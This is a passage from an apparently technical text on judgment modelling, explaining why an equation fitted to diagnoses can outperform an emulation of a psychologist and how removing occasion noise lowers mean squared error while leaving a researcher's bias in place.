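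To improve on the psychologist, one should choose the equation fitted to the diagnoses, although it matches the psychologist's ratings worst. A tolerance band is the wrong test for this purpose because a better judge should often disagree with the original. The band may also fail to distinguish this equation from an emulation of the psychologist. Rescaling the equation's predictions to the psychologist's average and spread would give a coefficient of individual agreement of about 0.48, above the previous section's pass mark of 0.445, even though its weights were chosen without the psychologist's ratings.

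Research proposals rarely have a known correct score, so a laboratory usually can't tell whether an emulation that departs from the researcher's typical judgment is better or worse. Removing occasion noise, however, lowers the mean squared error whatever the correct scores are. If the emulation gives every proposal the researcher's typical score, the bias stays the same and the noise term falls to zero. With the first section's figures, the mean squared error would fall by 0.45, the variance of a single scoring, but all of the researcher's lasting mistakes would remain.
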